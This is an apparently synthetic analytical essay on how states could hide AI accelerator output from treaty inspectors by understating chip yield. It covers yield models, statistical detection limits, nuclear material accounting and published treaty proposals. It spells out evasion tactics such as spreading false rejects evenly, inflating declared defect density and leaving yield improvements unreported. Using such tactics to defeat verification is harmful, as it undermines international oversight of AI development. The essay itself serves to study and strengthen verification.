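# Yield uncertainty as room for hidden chip production

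## Chip yield, declared output and material unaccounted for

Chip yield is the share of the chips a factory starts making that end up working. Factories make many chips at once on thin silicon discs called wafers, and no factory gets a working chip from every position on every wafer. Dust ruins circuits, machines misalign patterns, wafers break, and joints fail during assembly. Manufacturers keep their yields confidential because customers or rivals could use them to work out what each chip costs to make.

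The same figures matter for proposals to control artificial intelligence by treaty. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors called AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100. Several groups of researchers have proposed agreements under which states would cap the production of these processors or track each one from the factory onwards, though no such treaty exists. Under such a treaty, a factory would have to declare how many working chips it had made, and only the factory would know at first hand how many it had lost. A state that wanted accelerators outside the treaty could therefore report a lower yield than its factory achieved and keep the undeclared chips. These chips are hidden output, meaning working dies that a factory made but recorded as losses or never recorded at all.

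### From blank wafer to accelerator

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank wafer enters the line. Wafers for advanced chips are 300 millimetres across and move through the factory in batches called lots, usually of 25. Over roughly three months, machines lay down thin films, print patterns in a light-sensitive coating (lithography), etch those patterns into the material beneath and polish the surface, repeating the process for dozens of layers. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each containing the circuitry for one chip. Accelerator dies are big. The H100's is about 800 square millimetres, and some 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer.

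Some wafers are lost during production because they break, a machine runs the wrong recipe, or a measurement finds a layer too far out of tolerance to continue. The factory records these wafers as scrap, and the share of started wafers that survive is the line yield. Some faults can be corrected. If a lithography pattern lands in the wrong place, operators can strip the coating and print it again, because the silicon has not yet been permanently changed. This process, called rework, leaves the number of wafers unchanged but adds passes through the lithography machines, which makes it harder to infer output by counting passes.

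At wafer test, a machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die and runs electrical checks. The die yield is the share of dies on finished wafers that pass, and a die that fails is recorded as a reject. Other things equal, larger dies fail more often because a larger area is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

The line between passing and failing dies can move. Designers put spare processing cores on large dies so that a die with a few dead cores can still be sold with those cores switched off. Manufacturers also sort dies by speed and power consumption and sell them in different grades, a practice called binning. The company sets the specification that separates the lowest grade from the rejects, and can change it when demand changes.

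After wafer test, a saw cuts the wafer apart and the good dies go to packaging, often in another building and sometimes at another company. An accelerator die sits on a silicon base beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips. Parts warp and connections fail here too, and a failed assembly usually wastes a good die and its memory. Final test then runs the complete package at working speed and temperature. More packages fail at this stage, and the rest are binned again.

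### The balance an inspector would want to close

Each of these losses has a place in a simple account:

dies started = dies shipped + rejects + dies on scrapped wafers + work in progress

Dies started is the number of wafer starts multiplied by the die positions on each wafer. Rejects include dies that fail at wafer test or later. Work in progress covers wafers still on the line and tested dies waiting for packaging. If the account covers the period between two dates, the work in progress at the opening date goes on the left-hand side. Factories also run wafers they never intend to sell, to calibrate machines or try out design changes, and the account would be incomplete without them.

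Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. It loses 5 percent of the wafers on the line and 5 percent of the good dies in packaging and final test. Its true die yield is 60 percent, but it declares 50 percent. These percentages are illustrative and are not estimates for any real factory.

| | Honest account (60% die yield) | Understated account (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies started | 60,000 | 60,000 |
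| Dies on scrapped wafers | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Rejects at wafer test | 22,800 | 28,500 |
| Losses in packaging and final test | 1,710 | 1,425 |
| Accelerators shipped | 32,490 | 27,075 |
| Work in progress | 0 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 60,000. In the understated account, 5,700 working dies, a sixth of all the working dies the factory made, are listed as rejects. Each percentage point taken off the die yield moves 570 working dies into the rejects row. The example covers only 1,000 wafers. The biggest factories start tens of thousands a month, though only some of those carry accelerators.

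A low declared yield would not look suspicious in itself. *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, a trade-press article from Tom's Hardware, relays a report of low yields on AI processors that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes for Huawei. It attributes the low yields to extra production steps and to American sanctions, which have left SMIC short of spare parts and of outside engineers willing to service its machines. An inspector given that explanation could not easily tell how much of a declared loss it accounted for.

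### How nuclear accounting differs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that no material goes into weapons, has long relied on an account of the same general form. For a given plant over a given period,

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the stock a plant should hold according to its records and the stock measured there.

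In plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything. Weighing, sampling and analysing the material each introduce error, and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes an IAEA description of one facility whose stock may exceed a hundred tonnes, spread over pure powder, pellets, finished rods, rejects awaiting recycling and scrap of uneven composition. A measurement error of 0.1% on a hundred tonnes is a hundred kilograms. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce.

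Inspectors can count dies, unlike bulk nuclear material. A modern factory numbers every wafer and maps every die position, so the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) for dies should be zero, and measurement error could not explain even one missing wafer. This would give a chip inspector an advantage over a nuclear inspector.

A fuel pellet that fails its quality check still contains all of its uranium, so it stays in the account at full weight and the plant gains nothing by calling it bad. A chip treaty controls a die's ability to compute, and a factory that labels a good die a reject removes that ability from the account without changing the number of dies. The die count still balances, with the hidden output counted among the rejects. The uncertainty therefore depends on whether the dies that the factory calls bad are bad, and whether the discarded items still exist in a form that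 someone can count.

If the rejects remain on site, checking them takes little work. For spot checks on chips in data centres, Baker gives a formula for how many randomly chosen items an inspector must examine to have a probability p of finding at least one violation, when M of the N items are in violation. For a single round of checks, the number is log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N). In the understated account, 5,700 of the 28,500 declared rejects are good dies, so retesting eleven rejects gives a 90 percent chance of finding a working die.

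A state that understated its yield would remove the good dies from the reject bin. The bin would then hold 22,800 dies instead of the 28,500 listed in the records, and a count would reveal the shortfall. Counting fails if the factory has already crushed its rejects or sold them to a recycler. Broken silicon can only be weighed. Nuclear inspectors also have to rely on weighing material, but the chip inspector is in a worse position, because a die of this size weighs about a gram and a half, so the missing 5,700 weigh only around eight kilograms, and any waste silicon could replace them. Scrapped wafers raise the same problem, because recyclers strip and repolish them for use as test wafers.

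Binning creates a problem that retesting does not solve. A die may fail the company's specification because it draws too much power or runs too slowly, yet still be useful in a secret data centre whose owner cares little about electricity bills. A factory could therefore report its rejects truthfully by its own standard while many of them remained usable. A treaty would have to define a bad die by what it cannot do, which is a stricter test than whether a customer would buy it.

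### What treaty proposals ask of factories

Earlier work on AI agreements has considered the possibility that a declared factory might under-report its output. Baker lists the ways a state could get advanced AI chips to undeclared locations. In the first, the state reports its chip-making machines accurately but understates what they produce. The others are using undeclared machines inside a declared factory, running entirely undeclared factories, and diverting finished chips from storage, from transport or from the facilities that destroy old chips. Baker presents the inspection scheme as a demonstration that inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to chips, and explicitly does not recommend it as policy.

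Baker proposes detecting under-reporting with instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the factory's purchases for undeclared materials, and permanent monitoring of its perimeter and gates for undeclared shipments. These checks work well against a factory that runs extra wafers. Rework creates some ambiguity, but an undeclared wafer also has to pass through etching and deposition, steps that factories can seldom repeat, so instruments on several kinds of machine would detect it. The checks are weaker against understated yield, because the operator has declared every wafer and bought no undeclared silicon, so neither the machine instruments nor the purchasing records would show anything wrong. Detecting understated yield would require instruments on the test equipment, which holds the yield data, the information manufacturers least want to share. This bears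 on Baker's rough estimate that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, which assumes that inspectors can verify production levels without interrupting the factory, for example by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines.

The remaining option is to check what leaves the factory. The precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors posted outside former missile plants could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Eight kilograms of dies would fit in a suitcase, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to check people and scrap bins as well as lorries.

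Later proposals also call for inspectors in chip factories. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on production. This would bound the number of wafers but reveal little about how many of their dies work. The only way they list of evading factory inspections is to conceal manufacturing capability, and they do not mention false loss figures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to the die balance. They want inspectors, cameras and staff interviews to confirm that a factory has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production, and they include inventory audits. They rate all this as highly feasible within a year, but leave the details of production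 tracking to future work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts these ideas into legal text. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. Under Article VI, monitors would track each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any plant where they could not track production would have to stop producing chips, and the treaty's executive council could limit total annual output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also mentions factory inspections to verify that a plant does not exceed a maximum number of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a world registry to which factories would report their production volumes,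 with regular and surprise audits.

The most relevant clause in the MIRI draft is in Article V, which covers chips already in existence. The article treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working chips until the treaty body certifies their destruction, forbids states to destroy them without oversight, and bans salvaging their parts without permission. If this rule applied to factories, it would remove most of the benefit of falsely rejecting a working die, because the die would stay in the account, as a bad fuel pellet does, until an inspector had seen it destroyed. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to factories, because Article VI leaves the definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex, which may or may not cover a bare die that failed at wafer test.

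*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some form of production tracking, three include inspections of chip factories and two include caps on production. But the factory provisions in Baker, Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the MIRI draft give no figure for yield and set no limit on the losses a factory may declare. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions yield when it says that no rival matches the packaging operations of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, in scale or yield. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) studies what outsiders can verify inside a chip factory, but it focuses on whether a chip has been tampered with, not on how many chips the factory made.

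The gap matters because much of the literature treats new production as the easier part to monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes tracking new chips as considerably easier than finding those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking, together with controls on transfers and factories, would be enough today, and they conclude that inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty enters into force. Both judgments rest on how few companies and plants can make these chips. That is a good reason to think inspectors could get to every relevant factory, but a weaker reason to think they would know the die yield once inside. If working dies were diverted from factories year after year, inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard that search as the part of enforcement that breaks down first.

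A leak would not have to be enormous to matter. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and the 5,700 hidden dies are more than 300 times that threshold. Baker assumes that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. To hide 10,000 chips with the same ten-point understatement, the factory in the example would have to process about two thousand wafers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but may miss smaller ones.

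### Memory and packaging as second counts

To become an accelerator, a hidden die needs HBM, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity, and advanced packaging, where TSMC dominates. Memory and packaging each have their own accounts, separate from the count of dies. If an accelerator design uses six memory stacks, the 5,700 hidden dies need 34,200 stacks that the memory makers have not declared as sold to anyone else, as well as time on packaging machines that may already run at capacity. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft suggests monitoring memory production alongside the logic dies.

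However, memory makers also have yield losses. A stack consists of eight or more memory dies bonded together, and one bad joint can spoil it, so a manufacturer could hide good stacks by reporting them as rejects. To use the hidden dies, a state would have to arrange matching false losses at the logic and memory factories and find a packaging line outside the inspectors' view. As long as these plants belong to different companies in different countries, that would require a conspiracy across borders. A state with all three at home would need only its own companies to cooperate, and the MIRI draft notes that China is building a domestic supply chain that already produces notable AI chips.

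Comparing the accounts works best for detecting good dies that a factory falsely records as failures at wafer test. It works much less well when the factory falsely records a finished accelerator as a failure at final test. By then the package contains its memory and has been through the declared packaging line, so the memory and packaging accounts are consistent with the false record. Less production can be hidden this way, because final-test losses are normally a fraction of those at wafer test, and each failed unit is a sizeable object that an inspector can ask to see and retest before the factory destroys it.

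## Statistical models: how much output random variation can hide

If a factory records good dies as wafer-test failures, its account still balances, so an inspector who sees only the account has to judge the yield figure itself. One way is to predict the yield. Engineers have done this since the 1960s, mainly to estimate chip costs, with formulas that use little more than the die size, the density of defects in the process and an assumption about how those defects spread across the wafers. A state can hide dies within the random variation of an honest factory's output around a correct prediction, and within any error in the prediction.

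Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers in 400 lots of 25, and every wafer reaches the end of the line. Each wafer carries 60 dies of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100 die, for a total of 600,000 dies. The defect density, D0, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Measured values differ a good deal between factories, so this example uses a round 0.10. It also assumes that one defect anywhere on a die ruins it, ignoring the spare cores that let some accelerators work despite a defect.

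### The Poisson yield

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so at this density it collects about 71 fatal defects. If each one lands at random, the chance that a particular defect misses a particular die is 1 − 8/707. The die works only if all 71 miss it, and the chance of that is (1 − 8/707) raised to the power 71, or about 45 percent. For a die of area A on a wafer of area Aw, the general form is

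yield = (1 − A/Aw)^(D0·Aw) ≈ exp(−A·D0)

and the approximation gets better as the die gets smaller relative to the wafer. The right-hand side is the Poisson yield. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events, and exp(−A·D0) is the probability of counting zero defects on a die when the average count is A·D0. In the example the average is 0.8 defects per die, the yield is exp(−0.8) = 44.9 percent, and the factory makes about 270,000 good dies.

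Engineers find the formula convenient because defect densities add. If one process step contributes 0.03 defects per square centimetre and another 0.02, together they add 0.05 to D0, and an engineer can calculate how much yield a cleaner step would gain. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of university lecture notes, reports that the Poisson formula predicts yield accurately for dies up to about a quarter of a square centimetre. An accelerator die is 32 times that size, and the formula tends to predict too few working chips when dies are large.

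### Why clustered defects spare large dies

The Poisson formula underestimates yield on large dies because real defects cluster. A flaking film or a dirty machine drops many particles on one wafer, or one part of a wafer, and leaves others nearly clean. Several defects on the same die do no more harm than one. A lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County illustrates this with two sketches of a wafer holding 22 dies. Scattered defects leave 12 dies working, and clustered defects leave 17.

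The size of the effect depends on die area. If half the wafers in the example have a defect density of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, the average density is still 0.10. The clean wafers yield 67.0 percent and the dirty ones 30.1 percent, for an average of 48.6 percent, nearly four points above the Poisson figure. For a die of 1 square centimetre, the same mixture adds only a tenth of a point. The curve exp(−A·D) bends upwards, so clean wafers gain more than dirty ones lose, and the bend is much sharper when A is large.

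Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace the standard remedy to B. T. Murphy, who in 1964 let the defect density itself vary according to some probability distribution f(D). The yield becomes an average over that distribution:

yield = ∫ exp(−A·D) f(D) dD

Each choice of f gives a different formula. Murphy used a triangular distribution from zero to 2·D0, peaking at D0. In 1967, R. B. Seeds used an exponential distribution, in which very clean areas are the most common and a few are very dirty. Others in the early 1970s used the gamma distribution, whose spread is adjustable, and obtained the negative binomial model. The model's extra parameter, the cluster parameter α, is small when defects bunch strongly and large when they scatter evenly.

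| Model | Yield formula, with x = A·D0 | Expected yield in the example | Good dies | D0 that would explain a 44.9% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | exp(−x) | 44.9% | 269,600 | 0.100 |
| Murphy | ((1 − exp(−x))/x)² | 47.4% | 284,300 | 0.108 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | (1 + x/α)^(−α) | 51.0% | 306,100 | 0.123 |
| Seeds | 1/(1 + x) | 55.6% | 333,300 | 0.153 |

All four rows describe a factory with the same average defect density. The last column calculates defect density from yield, as an inspector who knew the yield would. A D0 figure therefore means little unless the model used to calculate it is also given.

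The negative binomial has become the usual yield model. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, reports that the American industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted it. *CATCH* (2025), a tool that estimates the cost of chips built from several dies, uses it. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) also uses it, on the grounds that the Poisson model misses defect clustering.

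The negative binomial model's prediction depends on α, which engineers can estimate if they have defect counts. The estimate is μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ is the average number of defects per die and σ² is the variance. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of roughly 0.3 to 7. In the example, the expected yield falls from 67.7 percent at α = 0.3 to 46.9 percent at α = 7. NPTEL's *Module 11*, from an Indian engineering course, suggests using the Poisson and Seeds results as lower and upper bounds on yield. The upper bound fails if α is below 1, because the negative binomial model then predicts a higher yield than Seeds.

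*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, writes one formula for both families and notes that the exponent is the cluster parameter in the negative binomial but the number of critical layers in Seeds's model. Critical layers are the printed layers, a few dozen at most, where most fatal defects occur. Two engineers could therefore put different values in the same formula and both follow standard practice.

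Engineers ignore some differences between yield models that can be large for an inspector. Leachman treats the negative binomial model with α of about 10 or more as essentially the Poisson model. At an α of 10, however, it predicts a yield of 46.3 percent, which in the example means 8,300 more good dies than the Poisson model predicts.

### What chance alone can hide

Even if the true average yield is 44.9 percent and the inspector knows it, actual output will differ from 270,000.

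If each die passed or failed independently with the same chance of passing, the standard deviation of the total number of good dies would be √(600,000 × 0.449 × 0.551), or about 385 dies, which is about 0.14% of output. For a single wafer, the standard deviation would be nearly four dies out of an average of 27. The relative variation is much smaller for the total because lucky and unlucky wafers largely offset each other.

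Yield also varies between lots, because machines drift and some batches of chemicals are worse than others. Bogdanov and colleagues model this as a hierarchy in which variation between areas of a wafer, between wafers and between lots each adds a term to the total variance. If lot yields have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that is 75 dies in a lot of 1,500. Over 400 independent lots, the standard deviation of total output is 75 × √400 = 1,500 dies. Including die-by-die chance, which has a standard deviation of 385 dies, raises this to about 1,550.

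If the inspector raises an alarm whenever output falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below expectation, an honest factory triggers it 5 percent of the time. For the alarm to catch a diversion 95 percent of the time, the diversion must reduce output by at least twice that, or 3.29 standard deviations. This is about 5,100 dies, or 1.9 percent of the good output. Nuclear inspectors set their alarms by the same reasoning, and also use sequential tests that accumulate evidence over many accounting periods.

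The detectable loss of 5,100 depends mostly on the assumed lot spread. It would be about 2,300 with a spread of 2 points and about 10,000 with a spread of 10 points. The assumption that lots are independent is more doubtful. If a worn machine affected every lot for weeks, so that yields rose and fell together in blocks of 40 lots, the factory would in effect have only ten independent batches, and the detectable loss would rise to about 31,000.

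The spread in yield between lots must also be consistent with the amount of defect clustering. If α is 2 and all the clustering comes from differences between lots, lot yields would have a standard deviation of 22 points, and the inspector could reliably detect only losses above about 21,700 dies. A 5-point spread is consistent with an α of 2 only if most of the clustering occurs within lots, either between wafers or between parts of the same wafer.

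### When the inspector does not know the baseline

An inspector would not normally know the true average, because manufacturers do not publish it, as *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) notes. Suppose the factory declares a defect density of 0.11 per square centimetre instead of the true 0.10. The predicted yield falls to exp(−0.88) = 41.5 percent, so the factory can declare 249,000 good dies and leave about 20,700 undeclared. That is four times the loss the inspector could have detected with a known baseline.

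Spread over 10,000 wafers, the missing dies come to about two per wafer, half the standard deviation of a single wafer's output from random variation alone. No individual wafer would look wrong, and only someone who already knew that the total should have been 270,000 would notice the shortfall.

The inspector would have to know D0 to within about 0.0024, or 2.4 percent of its value, to bring the room for hidden output back to 5,100 dies. Uncertainty about which yield model applies is harder to keep within that margin. A factory whose defects are strongly clustered could truthfully declare a defect density of 0.10 and let the inspector apply the Poisson formula. It would have 36,500 more good dies than the formula predicts if its yield followed the negative binomial model with α = 2, and 63,700 more if it followed the Seeds model.

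As production continues, the uncertainty from chance grows with the square root of output, because an honest factory's good and bad luck partly cancel. An error in the assumed D0 has the same sign on every wafer, so its effect grows in proportion to output. More data from the same factory reduce the relative uncertainty from chance, but they do not correct the error in D0 if the factory has biased all the data in the same way.

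Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, built this kind of error into a model for planning chip production. For each process, they gave D0 and α a range, drew one value of each at random, and applied that pair to every wafer in the run. The spread in their simulated costs widens as the target number of chips rises. This comes from uncertainty about the process, not from variance between wafers as they suggest, because every wafer in a run has the same D0 and α. For 45-nanometre production, an old generation, they assumed a D0 between 0.08 and 0.15 and an α between 4 and 8. Applied to the dies in the example, those ranges give yields from 33 to 55 percent, a span of about 135,000 dies. The ranges are modelling assumptions for a planner with no inside knowledge of the factory, which is roughly an inspector's position on the first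 day.

A record of past declarations would help the inspector detect a sudden change. If a factory had honestly reported a D0 of 0.10 for a year and then switched to 0.11, about 600 wafers would be enough to expose the change with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate and 95 percent detection rate, given independent lots with a 5-point spread. The factory would then have to explain what had got worse. It would do better to understate its yield from the first declaration onwards, or to leave later improvements unreported. Defect densities usually fall as a factory gains experience with a process. If D0 fell to 0.08 while the declaration stayed at 0.10, the real yield would be 52.7 percent and the factory could keep 46,800 dies from the next 10,000 wafers without any change in its declared figures.

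### Estimating the baseline from the factory's own data

Engineers who want to know how clean a process is separate random loss, which comes from the steady background of scattered defects, from systematic loss, which has a pattern in time or place, such as a bad batch or a weak wafer edge. A simple way to represent both is

Y = Ys · exp(−A·D0)

where Y is the die yield and Ys is the share of dies that escape systematic loss. The simplest version assumes that Ys does not depend on die size. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln Ys − A·D0, a straight line when ln Y is plotted against die area. Its slope gives the defect density, and the point where it meets zero area gives Ys. An inspector with yields for several die sizes could therefore estimate both numbers by regression.

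Products of different sizes made on the same production line provide one set of points. Suppose Ys is 0.95, D0 is 0.10, and the factory makes a 1 square centimetre phone chip alongside the 8 square centimetre accelerator. The phone chip yields 86.0 percent and the accelerator 42.7 percent. The logarithms of these yields differ by 0.70 and the areas differ by 7 square centimetres, so the slope gives a D0 of 0.10. Extending the fitted line back to zero area gives a Ys of 0.95.

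A wafer map, which records which die positions passed and which failed, can supply the points from a single product. Leachman calls the method windowing. The engineer treats each pair of neighbouring dies as one die of 16 square centimetres, which is good only if both dies work. Groups of three are treated as dies of 24 square centimetres, and so on. In the example with a Ys of 0.95, single dies yield 42.7 percent, pairs 19.2 percent and triples 8.6 percent. Each step multiplies the yield by 0.449, or exp(−0.8), which gives D0. Squaring the single-die yield and dividing by the pair yield gives Ys.

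Windowing would also help to choose between the yield models. With no systematic loss, the Poisson model predicts that both dies work in 20.2 percent of neighbouring pairs. If defect clusters are larger than a pair of dies, the negative binomial model with α of 2 predicts 30.9 percent, because neighbouring dies tend to work or fail together. With genuine wafer maps covering 300,000 pairs, an inspector would be very unlikely to confuse the two models. The choice of model would then be a much smaller source of uncertainty than it appears from the table of formulas.

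The regression can fail to detect falsified maps. Suppose the factory relabels one good die in thirteen as a reject, choosing them at random. Single-die yield is then multiplied by 0.923. A pair counts as good only if neither die has been relabelled, so pair yield is multiplied by 0.923 squared, and triple yield by 0.923 cubed. An extra 0.01 of defect density would cause the same reductions, so the regression would return a D0 of 0.11 instead of 0.10, along with the correct Ys.

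Cruder methods would be easier to detect. To hide 20,700 dies as bad batches, the factory would have to declare about 31 of its 400 lots a total loss, and an inspector could ask to see the machine records and the wafers. Labelling good dies near the rim as defective would make the edge look unusually poor. A cheating factory therefore has good reason to spread the false rejects evenly, because an inspector would then have little evidence of cheating without retesting them.

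Comparing products is harder to defeat, but it takes more than two of them. A straight line always passes through two points, so if the factory relabelled only accelerators, the phone chip and the accelerator would still fit a line, with an ordinary D0 of 0.111 and Ys of 96 percent. The accelerator would fall below the line only when a third or fourth product was added. To keep all the points in line, the factory would also have to hide about one percent of its phone chips. That would be difficult if a foreign customer had paid for the wafers and was counting the chips, but much easier if every customer answered to the same government.

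Even honestly reported products would not fall exactly on the line, because they differ in more than size. A defect in a sparse part of the circuit may do no damage, so *CATCH* replaces the area of the die with its critical area, the part where a defect causes a fault. If the accelerator's critical area were 10 percent smaller than the inspector assumed, its expected yield would be 48.7 percent instead of 44.9 percent, a difference of about 22,500 dies. Area and defect density enter the formula only as a product, so a given percentage error in either has the same effect. To determine the critical area, the inspector would need to study the chip's layout, which belongs to the designer.

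In *Characterizing the LSI Yield Equation from Wafer Test Data* (1984), Seth and Agrawal estimated the parameters of the yield equation from production test results. They used how the share of chips still passing falls as the wafer test's long series of patterns checks more of the circuit. The method needs only one product, but it relies on the detailed test log, which reveals more to an outsider than a pass count does and comes from equipment that the factory controls.

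Analysts can also get different answers from the same wafer maps by using different methods. Windowing sorts losses by whether they grow with die size, and edge losses do, so part of them ends up in D0. Leachman describes a second method that estimates the baseline from the best-performing positions. The analyst stacks the maps of many wafers, ignores the positions with visible problems, and finds the position with the highest average yield. In his example, with 755 wafers and 372 candidate positions, the best position yields 57 percent. The best of 372 positions should by luck sit about 2.78 standard deviations above the average, which puts the random-loss yield at 51.8 percent. The actual average is 43.1 percent, so Ys is 43.1/51.8, or 83.2 percent. Leachman notes that this method attributes more of the loss to systematic causes than windowing does. An inspector and a factory manager could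 therefore honestly disagree about whether a loss was part of the normal background.

Yield figures can also miss working dies near the edge of the wafer, because foundries typically leave dies there out of their calculations, according to *Integrated circuit yield*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE. If the example factory left out eight of the 60 positions on each wafer, and three in ten of the dies there worked, its yield figure would be accurate for the positions it counted but would omit 24,000 working dies. A treaty would have to list the positions that count, including those where few dies work.

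### Die size and volume

The effect of declaring a false defect density depends strongly on die size. The table compares a true D0 of 0.10 with a declared 0.11 under the Poisson model, assuming 10,000 wafers with 480 square centimetres of dies per wafer at every die size. The equivalents column counts hidden dies by area, so eight dies of 1 square centimetre count as one large die.

| Die area | Dies started | True yield | Declared yield | Hidden dies | Hidden dies, as 8 cm² equivalents | Gap between Poisson and Seeds |
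|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 4,800,000 | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43,200 | 5,400 | 0.4 points |
| 2 cm² | 2,400,000 | 81.9% | 80.3% | 38,900 | 9,700 | 1.5 points |
| 4 cm² | 1,200,000 | 67.0% | 64.4% | 31,500 | 15,800 | 4.4 points |
| 8 cm² | 600,000 | 44.9% | 41.5% | 20,700 | 20,700 | 10.6 points |

Small dies nearly always work, so a small change in defect density barely changes how many work, and the choice of model hardly matters. The hidden silicon is greatest at a die area of 1/D0, which is 10 square centimetres in this example. Larger dies work so rarely that there is less to hide. Lithography machines cannot quite print a 10-square-centimetre die in one exposure; *CATCH* gives the standard limit as 8.58 square centimetres. At this defect density, accelerator dies are therefore close to the size at which a false D0 hides the most silicon. Splitting the accelerator into four dies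 of 2 square centimetres would cut the hidden equivalents by more than half, before any losses in joining the dies.

Volume matters in a different way.

| Wafers | Good dies | Detectable loss, baseline known | As a share of good dies | Hidden by declaring 0.11 | As a share of good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 1,600 | 6.0% | 2,100 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 269,600 | 5,100 | 1.9% | 20,700 | 7.7% |
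| 100,000 | 2,696,000 | 16,100 | 0.6% | 207,300 | 7.7% |

In a small run of wafers, chance and a false baseline hide similar amounts of output, and below about 600 wafers chance hides more. At 100,000 wafers, an inspector who knew the true baseline could detect a loss as small as 0.6 percent of output, while falsely declaring a D0 of 0.11 would still hide 7.7 percent. Because the amount hidden by chance grows more slowly with volume than the amount hidden by a false baseline, better statistics would help least at the factories that make the most accelerators, unless the inspector could establish the baseline independently.

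### How many hidden chips would matter

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They chose this threshold so that verification would cover work near the frontier but not small computing clusters. By that measure, even the 5,100 dies that random variation can hide would matter, although some would fail in packaging. Smaller diversions are harder to detect. If the inspector knows the baseline, a diversion of 2,000 dies would trigger the alarm only about 36 percent of the time.

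A declared D0 of 0.11 hides enough dies for several such projects, and the gap between the Poisson and Seeds models would hide three times as many. These totals are for 10,000 wafers, fewer than the biggest factories start in a month.

Baker and colleagues also say that it may be practical to set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. Hidden output looks less threatening by that standard. With the same understatement of 0.01, a factory would have to process about 48,000 wafers to conceal 100,000 dies, and about 48,000 more for each further 100,000. The threshold is also meant to follow the best chips of the day, so dies hidden over several years would lose some of their value as newer ones replaced them.

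A state could combine this with other sources of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations in several places can add up, such as unreported computing in declared data centres combined with undeclared data centres. They also warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation. A few thousand dies a year from understated yield could supplement chips bought before the treaty or diverted after sale, and each source might be too small for the inspectors monitoring it to flag.

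## Surveys of working fabs: how far yields differ

An inspector who cannot establish a factory's defect density from its own data could compare its declared yield with the yields of other factories. If plants making similar chips all had similar yields, one that declared a far lower yield would stand out. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two research projects collected such figures from working factories (fabs) and published results without naming the companies. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, whose lecture notes describe the windowing method, worked on both.

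### The Berkeley study of the 1990s

The Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing study, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, surveyed fabs around the world between 1991 and 2000. Leachman and Hodges (1996), in *Benchmarking semiconductor manufacturing*, reported on 16 plants in the United States, Asia and Europe where the researchers had conducted interviews. Although the plants used very similar equipment and processes to make similar products, important measures of productivity differed by factors of three to five.

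Productivity depends on more than yield, since a plant can also waste machine time or labour. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) uses the same project's data to compare defect density, and reports substantial differences between plants, both in the first quarter of a new process and in how quickly defects fell afterwards. Plants that started with high defect density had great difficulty catching up, especially on the most advanced processes of the time.

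They estimated costs for eight processes used to make one generation of memory chip, using actual yields and assuming that every plant paid $1,000 per wafer, or about $15 per die before any losses. One early entrant paid almost $14 more per working die than the plant with the best yield. This roughly doubled its costs, so its yield must have been about half as high. Another process's working dies initially cost $1,466 more each than the best plant's, which implies that only about one die in a hundred worked. The gaps narrowed over time but had not closed after three years.

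As far as anyone knows, all of these fabs reported their yields honestly. A state starting up a new fab could therefore declare a very low yield for the first few months and cite them as precedent. It could also claim that its yield stayed that low for a long time.

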